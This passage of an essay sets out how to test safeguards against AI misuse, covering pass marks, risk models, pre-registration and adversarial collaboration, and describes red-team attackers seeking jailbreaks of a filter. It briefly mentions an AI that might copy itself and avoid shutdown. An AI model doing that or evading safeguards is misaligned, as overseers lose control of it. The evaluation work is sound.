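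People will disagree about these values. A developer loses money when it delays a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if a useless filter passes, so the developer will tend to accept weaker evidence than a critic would. Writing the values down at least shows whether the developer and critic disagree about the filter or about how much harm to tolerate.

### From effort to risk

The 10% limit on successful attacks is harder to justify in the same way, because a success rate doesn't show how much harm would follow and counts a universal jailbreak as one success among many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures how much effort an attack takes and uses that to estimate the risk. The estimate supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

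The testers start with a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent what someone pursuing a particular harmful project would ask. Hired attackers try to get answers to as many as they can, in any order. For each attacker, the testers plot the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards. A steep curve means the safeguards delay the attacker only a little. If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the curve is flat during the search and then rises sharply.

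Banning the attackers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the testers just tell the attackers when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The attackers earn a bonus for finding weaknesses. They own no shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

The testers then combine the curves and estimate E(r), the time needed to get round the safeguards for r requests. If people can use Q answers a day from an unprotected model, r answers take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards delay a person's progress but don't otherwise change it. The expected harm per year is

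R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who attempt the project each year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The risk that the AI adds is R with the protected model minus R with no model at all.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Twenty people a year attempt a project that takes 100 answers from an AI, and they can use two answers a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 50 days. Of the twenty people, 30% are willing to work that long and a tenth of those succeed, so there are 0.6 successes a year. If the safeguards add a day per answer, the project takes 150 days. Only 5% are willing to work that long and a tenth of those succeed, so there are 0.1 successes a year. If there would be 0.05 successes a year without any AI, the safeguards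 have cut the risk added by the AI from 0.55 successes a year to 0.05.

The company can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. If it would tolerate 0.1 added successes a year, the safeguards must slow the project enough that no more than 7.5% of people would finish it. A short test that finds no universal jailbreak would not be enough to show this. If someone could find one in ten days, the project would take 60 days instead of 150, and nearly as many people might finish it as without safeguards.

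Because attackers may find a new jailbreak after release, Clymer and colleagues propose that testing continue and that the company fix problems within a month. In their example simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A month would be much too slow for a harm that takes only a few days or a few answers, and they say their approach is hard to justify there.

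Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows precisely how many people would attempt such a project or how long they would persist, and a small change in these estimates could affect the result more than the whole test of the safeguards. Cautious estimates reduce the chance of passing weak safeguards, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The model's main advantage is that critics can see each assumption and calculate what would happen if it were wrong.

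### What companies have stated in advance

Companies rarely publish a pass mark of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, or above 25% for showing that these safeguards would meet its own standard. Companies often promised to develop mitigations later rather than specifying them in advance.

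Anthropic's policy came closest to requiring a decision rule. For models that needed its third level of safeguards, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. But because the policy left that evidence to be named later, outsiders could not tell from it how much would be enough. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues did not score the new one.

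The scores measure what companies published, and some companies may keep stricter thresholds private. Vague language may also be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. But if a company keeps its pass mark private, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the mark after seeing the results.

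### Three possible verdicts

If a test can only pass or fail a mitigation, testers have to treat weak evidence as conclusive. The plan for the filter therefore needs a third outcome, "inconclusive", and should specify what happens after it. If the company could keep adding attackers until the filter passed, a bad filter would have many chances to pass by luck. The plan should allow a fixed number of extra trials and set a stricter pass mark to account for checking the results a second time.

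| Verdict | Results | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Works as claimed | At least 40 of the 50 attackers succeed without the filter, at most 12 of the 200 succeed against it, and the 90% interval for the rise in refusals lies wholly below 0.5 points | Both inequalities hold for attackers like these with up to 50 attempts |
| Does not work as claimed | At least 28 of the 200 attackers succeed against the filter, or the 90% interval for the rise in refusals lies wholly above 0.5 points | At least one inequality is false, though the filter may still be better than nothing |
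| Undecided | Any other result | The evidence is too weak to confirm or refute the claim |

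## Registering the test before it is run

The company testing the invented filter now has a pass mark, a sample size and three possible verdicts. But if the plan exists only on the company's computers, staff could raise the pass mark from 12 successful attackers to 15 after seeing the results, and nobody outside would know. Pre-registration makes such changes visible because researchers deposit a dated copy of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis with a third party before they collect any data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

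### How a registered report works

Researchers first write the parts of a paper that come before the results: the question, the hypotheses, the design, the sample size and the planned analysis. They send this plan to a journal, where reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the design could answer it. A reviewer of the filter test might object that 50 attempts are too few, or that the harmful requests are so blatant that the chatbot would refuse them without a filter. The researchers can still fix such problems because reviewers raise them before the test is run, not after the paper is finished.

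If the plan is good enough, the journal grants acceptance in principle, a promise to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers carry out the plan properly. The researchers then collect the data. They may depart from the plan if they explain where and why, though the editor may send a large change back to the reviewers. In the second review, the reviewers check whether the researchers did what they planned and whether the conclusions follow from the data. They can't reject the paper because the filter failed or the result was inconclusive, but they can reject it if the test went so badly wrong that it couldn't answer the question, for example because the attackers couldn't beat even the unfiltered chatbot.

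The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013, but the idea is older. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, trace it to parapsychology, the field of Wiseman and Schlitz's staring experiments, where the editor Martin Johnson introduced a similar practice in the 1970s. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced language models.)

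Pre-registration alone is much easier than a registered report, because it needs only someone willing to time-stamp a document rather than a team of qualified reviewers (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*). But nobody checks whether a pre-registered plan is any good, and disappointing results can still go unpublished. A developer may never write up a filter that failed, and a critic whose attack failed may not find a journal willing to publish the result. The acceptance in principle that comes with a registered report solves the critic's problem and gives the developer less reason to hide a failure.

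### Evidence from psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is too high to reflect everything psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and many psychology studies are too small for that. Counting partly supported hypotheses as supported may explain some of the excess, but unpublished failures and flexible analysis probably explain much of it.

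The 52-point gap is still not a clean estimate of the effect of registered reports, because researchers choose the format themselves and may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. The first modern registered reports, published in 2014, repeated earlier studies, and people often repeat a study because they suspect it was wrong. The ordinary papers may also not be typical, because they came from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis". Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. A causal estimate would require a journal to choose at random which of a set of good plans to accept before the results are known.

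A later comparison looked at pre-registration without advance review, matching 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 ordinary ones on related topics. Results were positive for 69% of hypotheses in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the pre-registered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites this comparison among its evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the comparison does not support that claim.

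The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in the other studies. Researchers had also calculated the sample size they needed in 55% of the pre-registered studies, compared with 23% of the others. Even these differences may arise because careful researchers are more likely to pre-register.

The difference between 44% and 69% does not measure the effect of advance review, because the later comparison counted many results per paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted one. But the two findings together fit the view that a promise to publish does more to bring out negative results than a dated plan does. The later comparison included only published studies, so it missed any pre-registered failures that researchers did not publish.

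### A registered study of AI safety

David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* is a pre-registered study of whether models become less safe inside a scaffold, software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting up a task. Gringras gave six models the same test questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored responses after exclusions. The registration included the hypotheses, the scoring rules and a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction, which Gringras considered the smallest change that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

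One scaffold split each question into parts for the model to answer separately, and lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points. Another, which resembles a mitigation, had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer for safety and accuracy. It lowered the share by 0.8 points. That fall was statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval, from 0.28 to 1.37 points, lay inside the margin. Because the margin was already on record, Gringras could not decide afterwards whether a fall of that size mattered.

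However, the small average hid larger changes on individual tests. The critic lowered scores by about 7.5 points on a test of social bias and raised them by 4.1 on a test of truthfulness. When Gringras applied the margin to each scaffold on each of the four tests, only 4 of the 12 combinations met it. Registering a margin safeguards only the comparison it applies to, and the main comparison here averaged tests that measure quite different things.

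Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so a program could mark them against an answer key. Gringras used an AI grader for the other 19% of responses, after a program had removed signs of which model and scaffold produced each one.

Gringras also listed 29 analysis choices in advance, from the model used as grader to the length at which responses were cut off. The main robustness check varied only three choices, in 18 combinations, and a wider check varied nine, in 384. The registration had called for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 combinations. The scaffold that split questions looked harmful in all 18 combinations of the main check and in 249 of the 256 combinations in the wider check that used this scaffold. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the choices that were varied. Readers can also use the list to see how many choices were never varied.

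The scoring rule mattered more, since keyword matching would have distorted four of the five exploratory findings. An earlier version of the paper had used keyword matching, although the registration specified an AI grader. When Gringras switched to the registered method, an apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 became a rise of 3.6, and the apparent rate of information leaks from one scaffold's intermediate steps dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. Registration hadn't prevented the mistake, but it gave Gringras a reason to prefer one scoring rule regardless of which results looked better.

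Some of the registered questions turned out not to test safety. Gringras had labelled 500 of them as a test of sycophancy, but they asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. A model could answer them correctly without resisting any pressure to please the user. Gringras therefore wrote an addendum to the plan, replaced these questions with 500 in which a user expresses a strong opinion, and kept the originals to check whether scaffolds harm factual recall.

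No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on the factual questions. On the real sycophancy questions that replaced them, the scaffold that split questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. If Gringras had kept to the original plan, the paper would have presented results about factual recall as results about sycophancy. Preregistration protects the amended test less than the rest of the study, because Gringras had already begun collecting data. In a registered report, a reviewer who read a few of the questions might have caught the error at the start.

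Gringras published a table of departures from the plan, including a different statistical model and a sixth AI model added later. A follow-up experiment was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 were already in the main data, and Gringras didn't run the registered tests on them, so the paper treats those results as descriptive. The paper also reports predictions that failed, including one that scaffolds would have no effect on truthfulness. The scaffold that split questions lowered it by 19.3 points. Zhang and colleagues' prediction about ECSO also failed. Because both predictions were registered, nobody can now rewrite them to fit the results.

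Registering a test does not protect it against ordinary bugs. In a side experiment, a scoring program sometimes counted the word "I" in a sentence as a choice of option I, which created much of a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Correcting the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the responses, after checks using different analysis choices had missed it.

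### Registering an attack that nobody has designed yet

The main objection to registering a test of a defence is that nobody can write down an adaptive attack in advance, because attackers change it whenever it fails. Requiring them to register their exact prompts would limit them to a static attack set.

The obvious answer is to register the search instead of the attack. Hofman and colleagues draw a similar distinction in predictive modelling, where a researcher can commit to a procedure for choosing variables without naming the variables it will choose. For the invented filter, the division could look like this:

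| Part of the test | Fixed in the registration | Left to the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full description of the filter, but only ordinary messages to the chatbot | How to use what they know |
| Budget | 50 attempts each, within 20 hours | How to spend the attempts and the time |
| Attackers | How the company recruits and pays 250 people, and assigns them by lot | Their methods and tools |
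| Stopping rule | Stop at the first confirmed success or when the budget runs out | When to abandon one approach for another |
| Grader | What counts as specific harmful help, and who confirms it | Nothing |
| Analysis | Pass at 12 or fewer successes out of 200, fail at 28 or more, and a rule for people who quit | Nothing |

The rule for counting attackers who quit can decide whether the filter passes. Suppose 20 of the 200 attackers give up early and 12 of the other 180 succeed. If the company counts the 20 as failed attacks, the filter passes. If it leaves them out, the filter fails, because a filter with a true attack success rate of 10% would do this well about 8% of the time, and the company had accepted only a 3% chance of that. A developer would prefer the first rule and a critic the second, and either could defend their choice after the test.

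The two-stage registration that Hofman and colleagues designed for predictive models would work well for attackers who develop a method on practice requests and then apply it to new ones. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the data, the metric and the baselines. When the model is finished, they register its details, any changes to the plan and whether they have already seen the test data, and then they run the test. Attackers could register the terms of the search, develop the attack, deposit a copy of it, and then run it once on requests they have never seen.

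Human attackers who adapt to every reply have no finished attack to deposit, so they can register only the terms of the test, including rules for changing the plan. Vaccaro proposes such rules for staged experiments, for example switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. The company could commit to recruiting more skilled attackers if fewer than 8 of the first 10 beat the unfiltered chatbot in a trial run.

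Registration in this form is most valuable for success rates and for failed attacks. When a company reports that only 12 of 200 attackers got through, readers need to know that the company didn't stop the test early, drop the best attackers or redefine success. A single successful attack doesn't need to be registered if other people can repeat it. But a critic who says that a filter hardly slows attackers down is making a claim about a rate, so they should register their test too.

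Attackers will often learn something the plan didn't cover. They may find after the test that the filter fails at 500 attempts, or that a different kind of access defeats it completely. They should publish this separately from the registered result, because the company set its pass mark for 50 attempts. They can then use the finding as the hypothesis for the next registered test.

Two teams with the same access and budget may differ enormously in skill, which the terms of the search can't fully describe, so the plan also has 50 people attack the unfiltered chatbot. A developer can also register a budget so small that hardly any attack could succeed. Hofman and colleagues similarly warn that researchers can pre-register a poor metric. A dated plan makes a weak test easier to recognise, but only a reviewer or critic with some say over the plan can strengthen the test.

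### Speed, secrecy and exploration

Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments for and against registration in NLP as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic says the field moves too fast for an extra round of review, and that the reviewers would be the same busy people who do the research. The supporter replies that experiments on large models are now expensive, so early advice could prevent a costly failure, and that reviewers who know the plan will read the final paper faster. Some journals shorten the wait for review by finding reviewers before the plan arrives, and pre-registration without review of the plan avoids the wait.

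The models may also change while reviewers read the plan. A team can allow for this by registering a rule, such as testing whichever version the company offers on the day the attacks begin. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro asks researchers to record the exact version and date of access, and to keep complete logs. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

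There is little direct evidence on how AI researchers behave when they pre-register. Hofman and colleagues tried their template on six PhD students. In a 90-minute session, each student filled in the forms, built a model to predict depression in teenagers from a survey, and gave an interview. Several students needed reminders to commit to a plan before training. One later came to prefer a different way of filling in missing data but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described reusing the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading. Five saw benefits in registration, and some worried about the time it takes. With six students and no comparison group, the trial can't show that registration improves results, but it suggests that people need to understand the purpose of a form for it to work.

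Publishing a full test plan is riskier in safety research than in most fields, because a list of harmful requests or a description of a promising attack could help real attackers. The developer could also tune the filter to the plan before the test. Existing registries let researchers time-stamp a document and keep it private until they choose to release it. For the most dangerous material, a team could publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. A trusted reviewer could later check the file against the code. The access, budget, grader and pass mark can usually be public from the start, but the developer should fix the version of the filter before seeing these details.

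Søgaard and colleagues also worry that registration would steer researchers towards safe, predictable hypotheses, and that people who have publicly backed an idea would defend it harder. Someone could also register an idea just to claim it and never do the work. These concerns are reasonable, but the dialogue offers little evidence of how often any of this happens. On the first concern, Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory.

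Søgaard and colleagues recommend requiring registration only where a wrong result could have serious consequences. By that standard, someone trying out a new type of jailbreak wouldn't need to register, but a company would if it planned to rely on a filter's test result to release a model with dangerous knowledge. They argue against a wider requirement partly on the grounds that researchers in an open field quickly correct each other's mistakes. That argument is weaker for a filter inside a private system, because outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. Vaccaro points out that even public code reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to report.

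The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can secretly run the experiment before registering it. In psychology, recruiting and paying participants limits how often they can do this. In AI, a developer could run an automated test of a filter in an afternoon, see the filter pass, and register the test the next day. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, the wording and other choices. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as proof that the result was robust.

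Some economists have asked what good it does to register an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for the result they want. The proposed template has researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They can still lie on the form, but making a false statement on the record is riskier than leaving something out of a paper.

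Testing on new requests, chosen by someone else after registration, would remove any advantage that came from luck in the secret runs, but not the advantage of a favourable design. In Landy and colleagues' study, designs that gave large effects in one sample generally did so again in the next. A developer who has learned in private that old attacks and a lenient grader make the filter look better than it is can register exactly that test, follow the plan fully, and get the same misleading result on new requests.

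## Having supporters and critics design the test together

Critics who helped write the plan would object to a test slanted in the filter's favour. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree about a question design the study together and agree in advance how they will interpret the results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, argue that pre-registration doesn't ensure that researchers consider the conditions under which an effect is likely to occur. They warn that even a large study that varies those conditions may measure them badly if nobody on the team has a competing view. The usual alternative is an exchange like the one over Borjas and Breznau's immigration study, in which each side chose its own analyses and neither accepted the other's.

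### The first collaborations

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results on workplace goals. Erez had found that people commit more to a goal, and perform better, if they help to set it, while Latham had found that helping to set it makes little difference. The two designed four experiments to settle the matter, with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, and all three published the results in 1988.

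*It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies and listed every difference in procedure that might explain their conflicting results. Some of these differences had never appeared in their papers. In his instructions, Latham thanked participants and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez gave only the score to reach and the time allowed.

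The instructions had mainly caused the conflict. When experimenters explained an assigned goal and encouraged people to accept it, it worked as well as a goal people had helped to set. Latham and Erez would probably not have discovered this by reading each other's papers. The published article disclosed the experimenters' mistakes and ended with separate comments from all three, who still disagreed on some points.

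Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on human judgement, later had the same idea independently and named it adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), then apologised to Latham, Erez and Locke in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later.

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about a well-known error. People read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who had protested against nuclear power, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some versions of the problem ask how many people like Linda fit each description. Hertwig thought the word "and" confused people in these versions, since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group. He predicted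 that the error would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

After a joint experiment, each side proposed one more. Hertwig removed the unrelated occupations that participants had also been judging, and Kahneman added several and asked people to rank them. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description:

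| Experiment | Unrelated items | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | 1 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's proposal | 0 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's proposal | 5 | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The error disappeared in Hertwig's experiment and appeared in Kahneman's, so each man's design gave the result he favoured. Hertwig concluded that researchers can apparently make the error appear or disappear by choosing particular unrelated items. Both men had also expected the phrase "who are" to remove the error, but it did not do so in the joint experiment. Neither gave up his theory, but Hertwig accepted that confusing wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions prevent it.

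The paper ends with a set of rules for other researchers, which include the following:

- Before publishing a critique, consider proposing a joint study, with a trusted colleague as arbiter if the disagreement is deep.
- Agree on a first study that tests the opposing claims. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter records the answers.
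- Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
- Publish one article with everyone as an author. If disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand.
- Give the arbiter control of the data, and permission to publish with one side if the other withdraws.
- Set deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

Kahneman's lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* shows why both sides should write down their interpretations before the test. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. She agreed that a certain result would contradict her theory, and he designed experiments that he expected to produce it. They did, and within minutes she had explained why the result fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. Kahneman calls this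 a gain of 15 IQ points. People find it hard to imagine in advance how their theory could explain an awkward result, but once they know the result, they can work backwards to a slightly modified theory.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory believe that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of brain cells influences itself, and they expect to find its basis mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory believe that it arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central role.

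*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which supporters of each theory agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while one of three methods recorded their brain activity. For two of the methods, the team developed its analysis on a third of the participants and reported results only from the rest.

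Both theories passed some tests and failed others. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that certain visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture, but the researchers found no lasting synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but this was generally missing.

Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. Supporters of integrated information theory did say that the results supported their theory overall, and suggested that the failed prediction was quite possibly due to too few electrodes in the relevant areas. Their explanation had some basis, since only 12 electrodes were in those areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation. The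 supporters also complained that the team had relaxed a registered rule for choosing electrodes, but the team replied in the paper that the stricter rule gave similar results. The two camps would have had less to argue about if they had agreed beforehand on a minimum number of electrodes. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) likewise argues that the study's more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the vagueness of the theories.

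The quarrel also spread to people who had never agreed to the design. The New York Times (2025) reported that one reviewer, Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully. He felt that the researchers hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain they would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. A company that designs a test with one group of critics should likewise expect objections from critics who weren't part of the agreement.

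Ferrante and colleagues set out the challenges to each theory, let both camps respond, and left readers to judge which theory the evidence favored. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects take years, cost millions and cover only a few of more than two dozen theories, and that theorists may revise a theory that fails. A test of a filter should be easier to interpret, because the company can freeze one version and state its claim as a number. If that version fails, revising the filter afterward doesn't change the result.

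### What a collaboration achieves when few people change their minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls in which participants had to summarise each other's views. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the response of governments and the public to AI, so not all of this small change was due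 to the debate.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's forecast and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

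The project did help to explain the disagreement. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The two groups also often cared most about different questions, so a joint test of a mitigation may need to include a separate result for each side.

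Opinions moved more in a dispute that an experiment could settle. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two pre-registered studies. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Nobody ran the same collaboration without AI, so the study can't show whether the models helped. The camps may have converged more because the question was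 narrow and measurable, as a claim about a filter can also be.

Theorists choose experiments that seem likely to support their view, a bias Kahneman thinks they don't fully notice. Joint design can correct this even when neither side is persuaded, because an opponent pushes for experiments that might embarrass them. The results can also persuade other people. Kahneman recalls that psychologists whose "priming" studies failed to replicate never conceded, but that everyone now knows a graduate student would be unwise to build a career on such studies. Similarly, the people who decide whether to release the chatbot need a trustworthy result about the filter, whether or not the developer and the critics accept it.

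The people who have tried the method mostly speak well of it. Isch and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars reported high-quality results and mostly minor conflicts, though the projects took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations. This is weak evidence that the method gives more accurate answers, because the scholars had chosen to take part and were judging their own projects.

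### Designing the filter test together

Suppose the company behind the invented filter invites a group of critics to help design the test. They should begin by agreeing on what they dispute. Drawing on the experience of 15 neuroscience teams, Blohm, Isik and colleagues report in *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024) that part of a controversy often comes from different definitions of the same word. For some teams, the disagreement largely disappeared once they had settled their definitions. If the company says its filter "works" and means that it makes successful attacks rarer, while the critics take "works" to mean that no attack succeeds, they may not need an experiment.

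The company then states its threat model and certifies in writing that the critics' copy of the filter is set up correctly, so that it can't complain later that they attacked a poor copy. The certificate should also list what information the filter receives because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a test can give the defence too much, as well as withholding too much from the attacker.

As a further precaution, McQueen and Müller (2026) suggest in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* that before raising objections, the critic should formulate the strongest version of the theory and practise defending it while its advocate checks for mistakes. Critics of a filter could likewise configure and tune it themselves under the developers' supervision. They would then be less likely to base an attack on a misunderstanding, and might notice weaknesses they wouldn't have seen from outside.

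The critics may use any attack that fits the threat model, without revealing it beforehand. Both sides agree on the grader, the baseline and the pass mark before anyone attacks. A pass mark can be useful even if partly arbitrary. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* was a collaboration between the researchers behind a disputed finding, their critics and an impartial referee. The original researchers registered 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions. The paper describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could change it after seeing the data.

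Before the test, each side also writes down what it expects and how it would explain an unwelcome result. The company might expect about 10 of the 200 attackers to get through, and the critics at least 60. If 70 succeed, the company might say that real attackers would know less about the filter. If only 8 succeed, the critics might say that the attackers were unskilled. Both sides can then address these explanations in the test's design. The company either accepts attackers who know exactly how the filter works or changes its threat model, and the critics agree that the attackers are skilled enough if at least 40 of 50 beat the unfiltered chatbot.

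Experiments cannot settle some disagreements, such as whether 50 attempts is a realistic budget. McQueen and Müller designed their five-step template for such disputes. The two sides identify the weak points in the advocate's view, and the critic builds the strongest version of it. The critic then develops objections, and the advocate tries to answer them using existing arguments. They repeat these last two steps until the advocate concedes that the view needs revision, or the critic concedes that a new argument has answered the objection. The evidence that this works comes mainly from McQueen and Müller's own two projects, in which they swapped roles.

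McQueen and Müller's condition for success would also be a poor rule for publishing tests of mitigations. They consider a collaboration not yet worth publishing if the advocate answers every objection easily. But when well-equipped critics fail to find a serious weakness in a filter, that is important evidence, and leaving it unpublished would recreate the bias that registered reports try to remove.

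### Letting each side run both tests

If the company and the critics still prefer different tests, each side can run both instead of settling on one. This is called a crossed design. In a hypothetical example, the company's preferred test gives attackers no description of the filter and 10 attempts each, while the critics' gives them a full description and 200 attempts each. A neutral party randomly assigns 400 attackers, 100 to each combination of test and side, and each side briefs and supervises its own attackers. The filter version, harmful requests and grader are the same for all four groups.

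| Attackers who succeed, out of 100 | Company runs the test | Critics run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred test | 4 | 6 |
| Critics' preferred test | 22 | 48 |

If each side had run only its own test, the company would have reported 4% and the critics 48%, and nobody could have said how much of the gap came from the design. With all four results, testers can average the effect of changing the test across the two teams, and the effect of changing the team across the two tests:

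- effect of the test = [(22 − 4) + (48 − 6)] / 2 = 30 points
- effect of the team = [(6 − 4) + (48 − 22)] / 2 = 14 points

Together these averages account for the 44-point gap, but the effect of the team varied by test. It was 26 points in the critics' test and only 2 points in the company's, which could easily be luck. Attackers were assigned to teams at random, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain this difference. The critics may have given better advice, or the company may have given its attackers less encouragement. The two sides can compare their briefings to find out, much as Latham and Erez compared their instructions.

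Researchers have already used parts of this design. Wiseman and Schlitz each ran the same staring experiment, which let them compare only experimenters. Hertwig and Kahneman compared only designs, because each proposed an experiment but Mellers collected all the data. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a consortium that builds different experiments around different theories of consciousness and has several teams check the analyses, including the theorists' own.

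The full design is expensive with 400 human attackers and much cheaper with automated attacks. In the automated version, each team would choose and tune the attack programs within the same budget.

### How a joint test can go wrong

The two sides may agree on a test that doesn't settle their disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that searching for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises on peripheral questions. Blohm and colleagues describe a similar danger of "watering down" the debate when a team looks for middle ground.

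A compromise on the number of attempts can have the same effect. Suppose the company thinks that each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the critics think it is 2%. If attempts are independent, the two sides would expect these results from 50 attackers:

| Attempts per attacker | Successful attackers if the company is right | Successful attackers if the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0 | 1 |
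| 50 | 5 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 50 |

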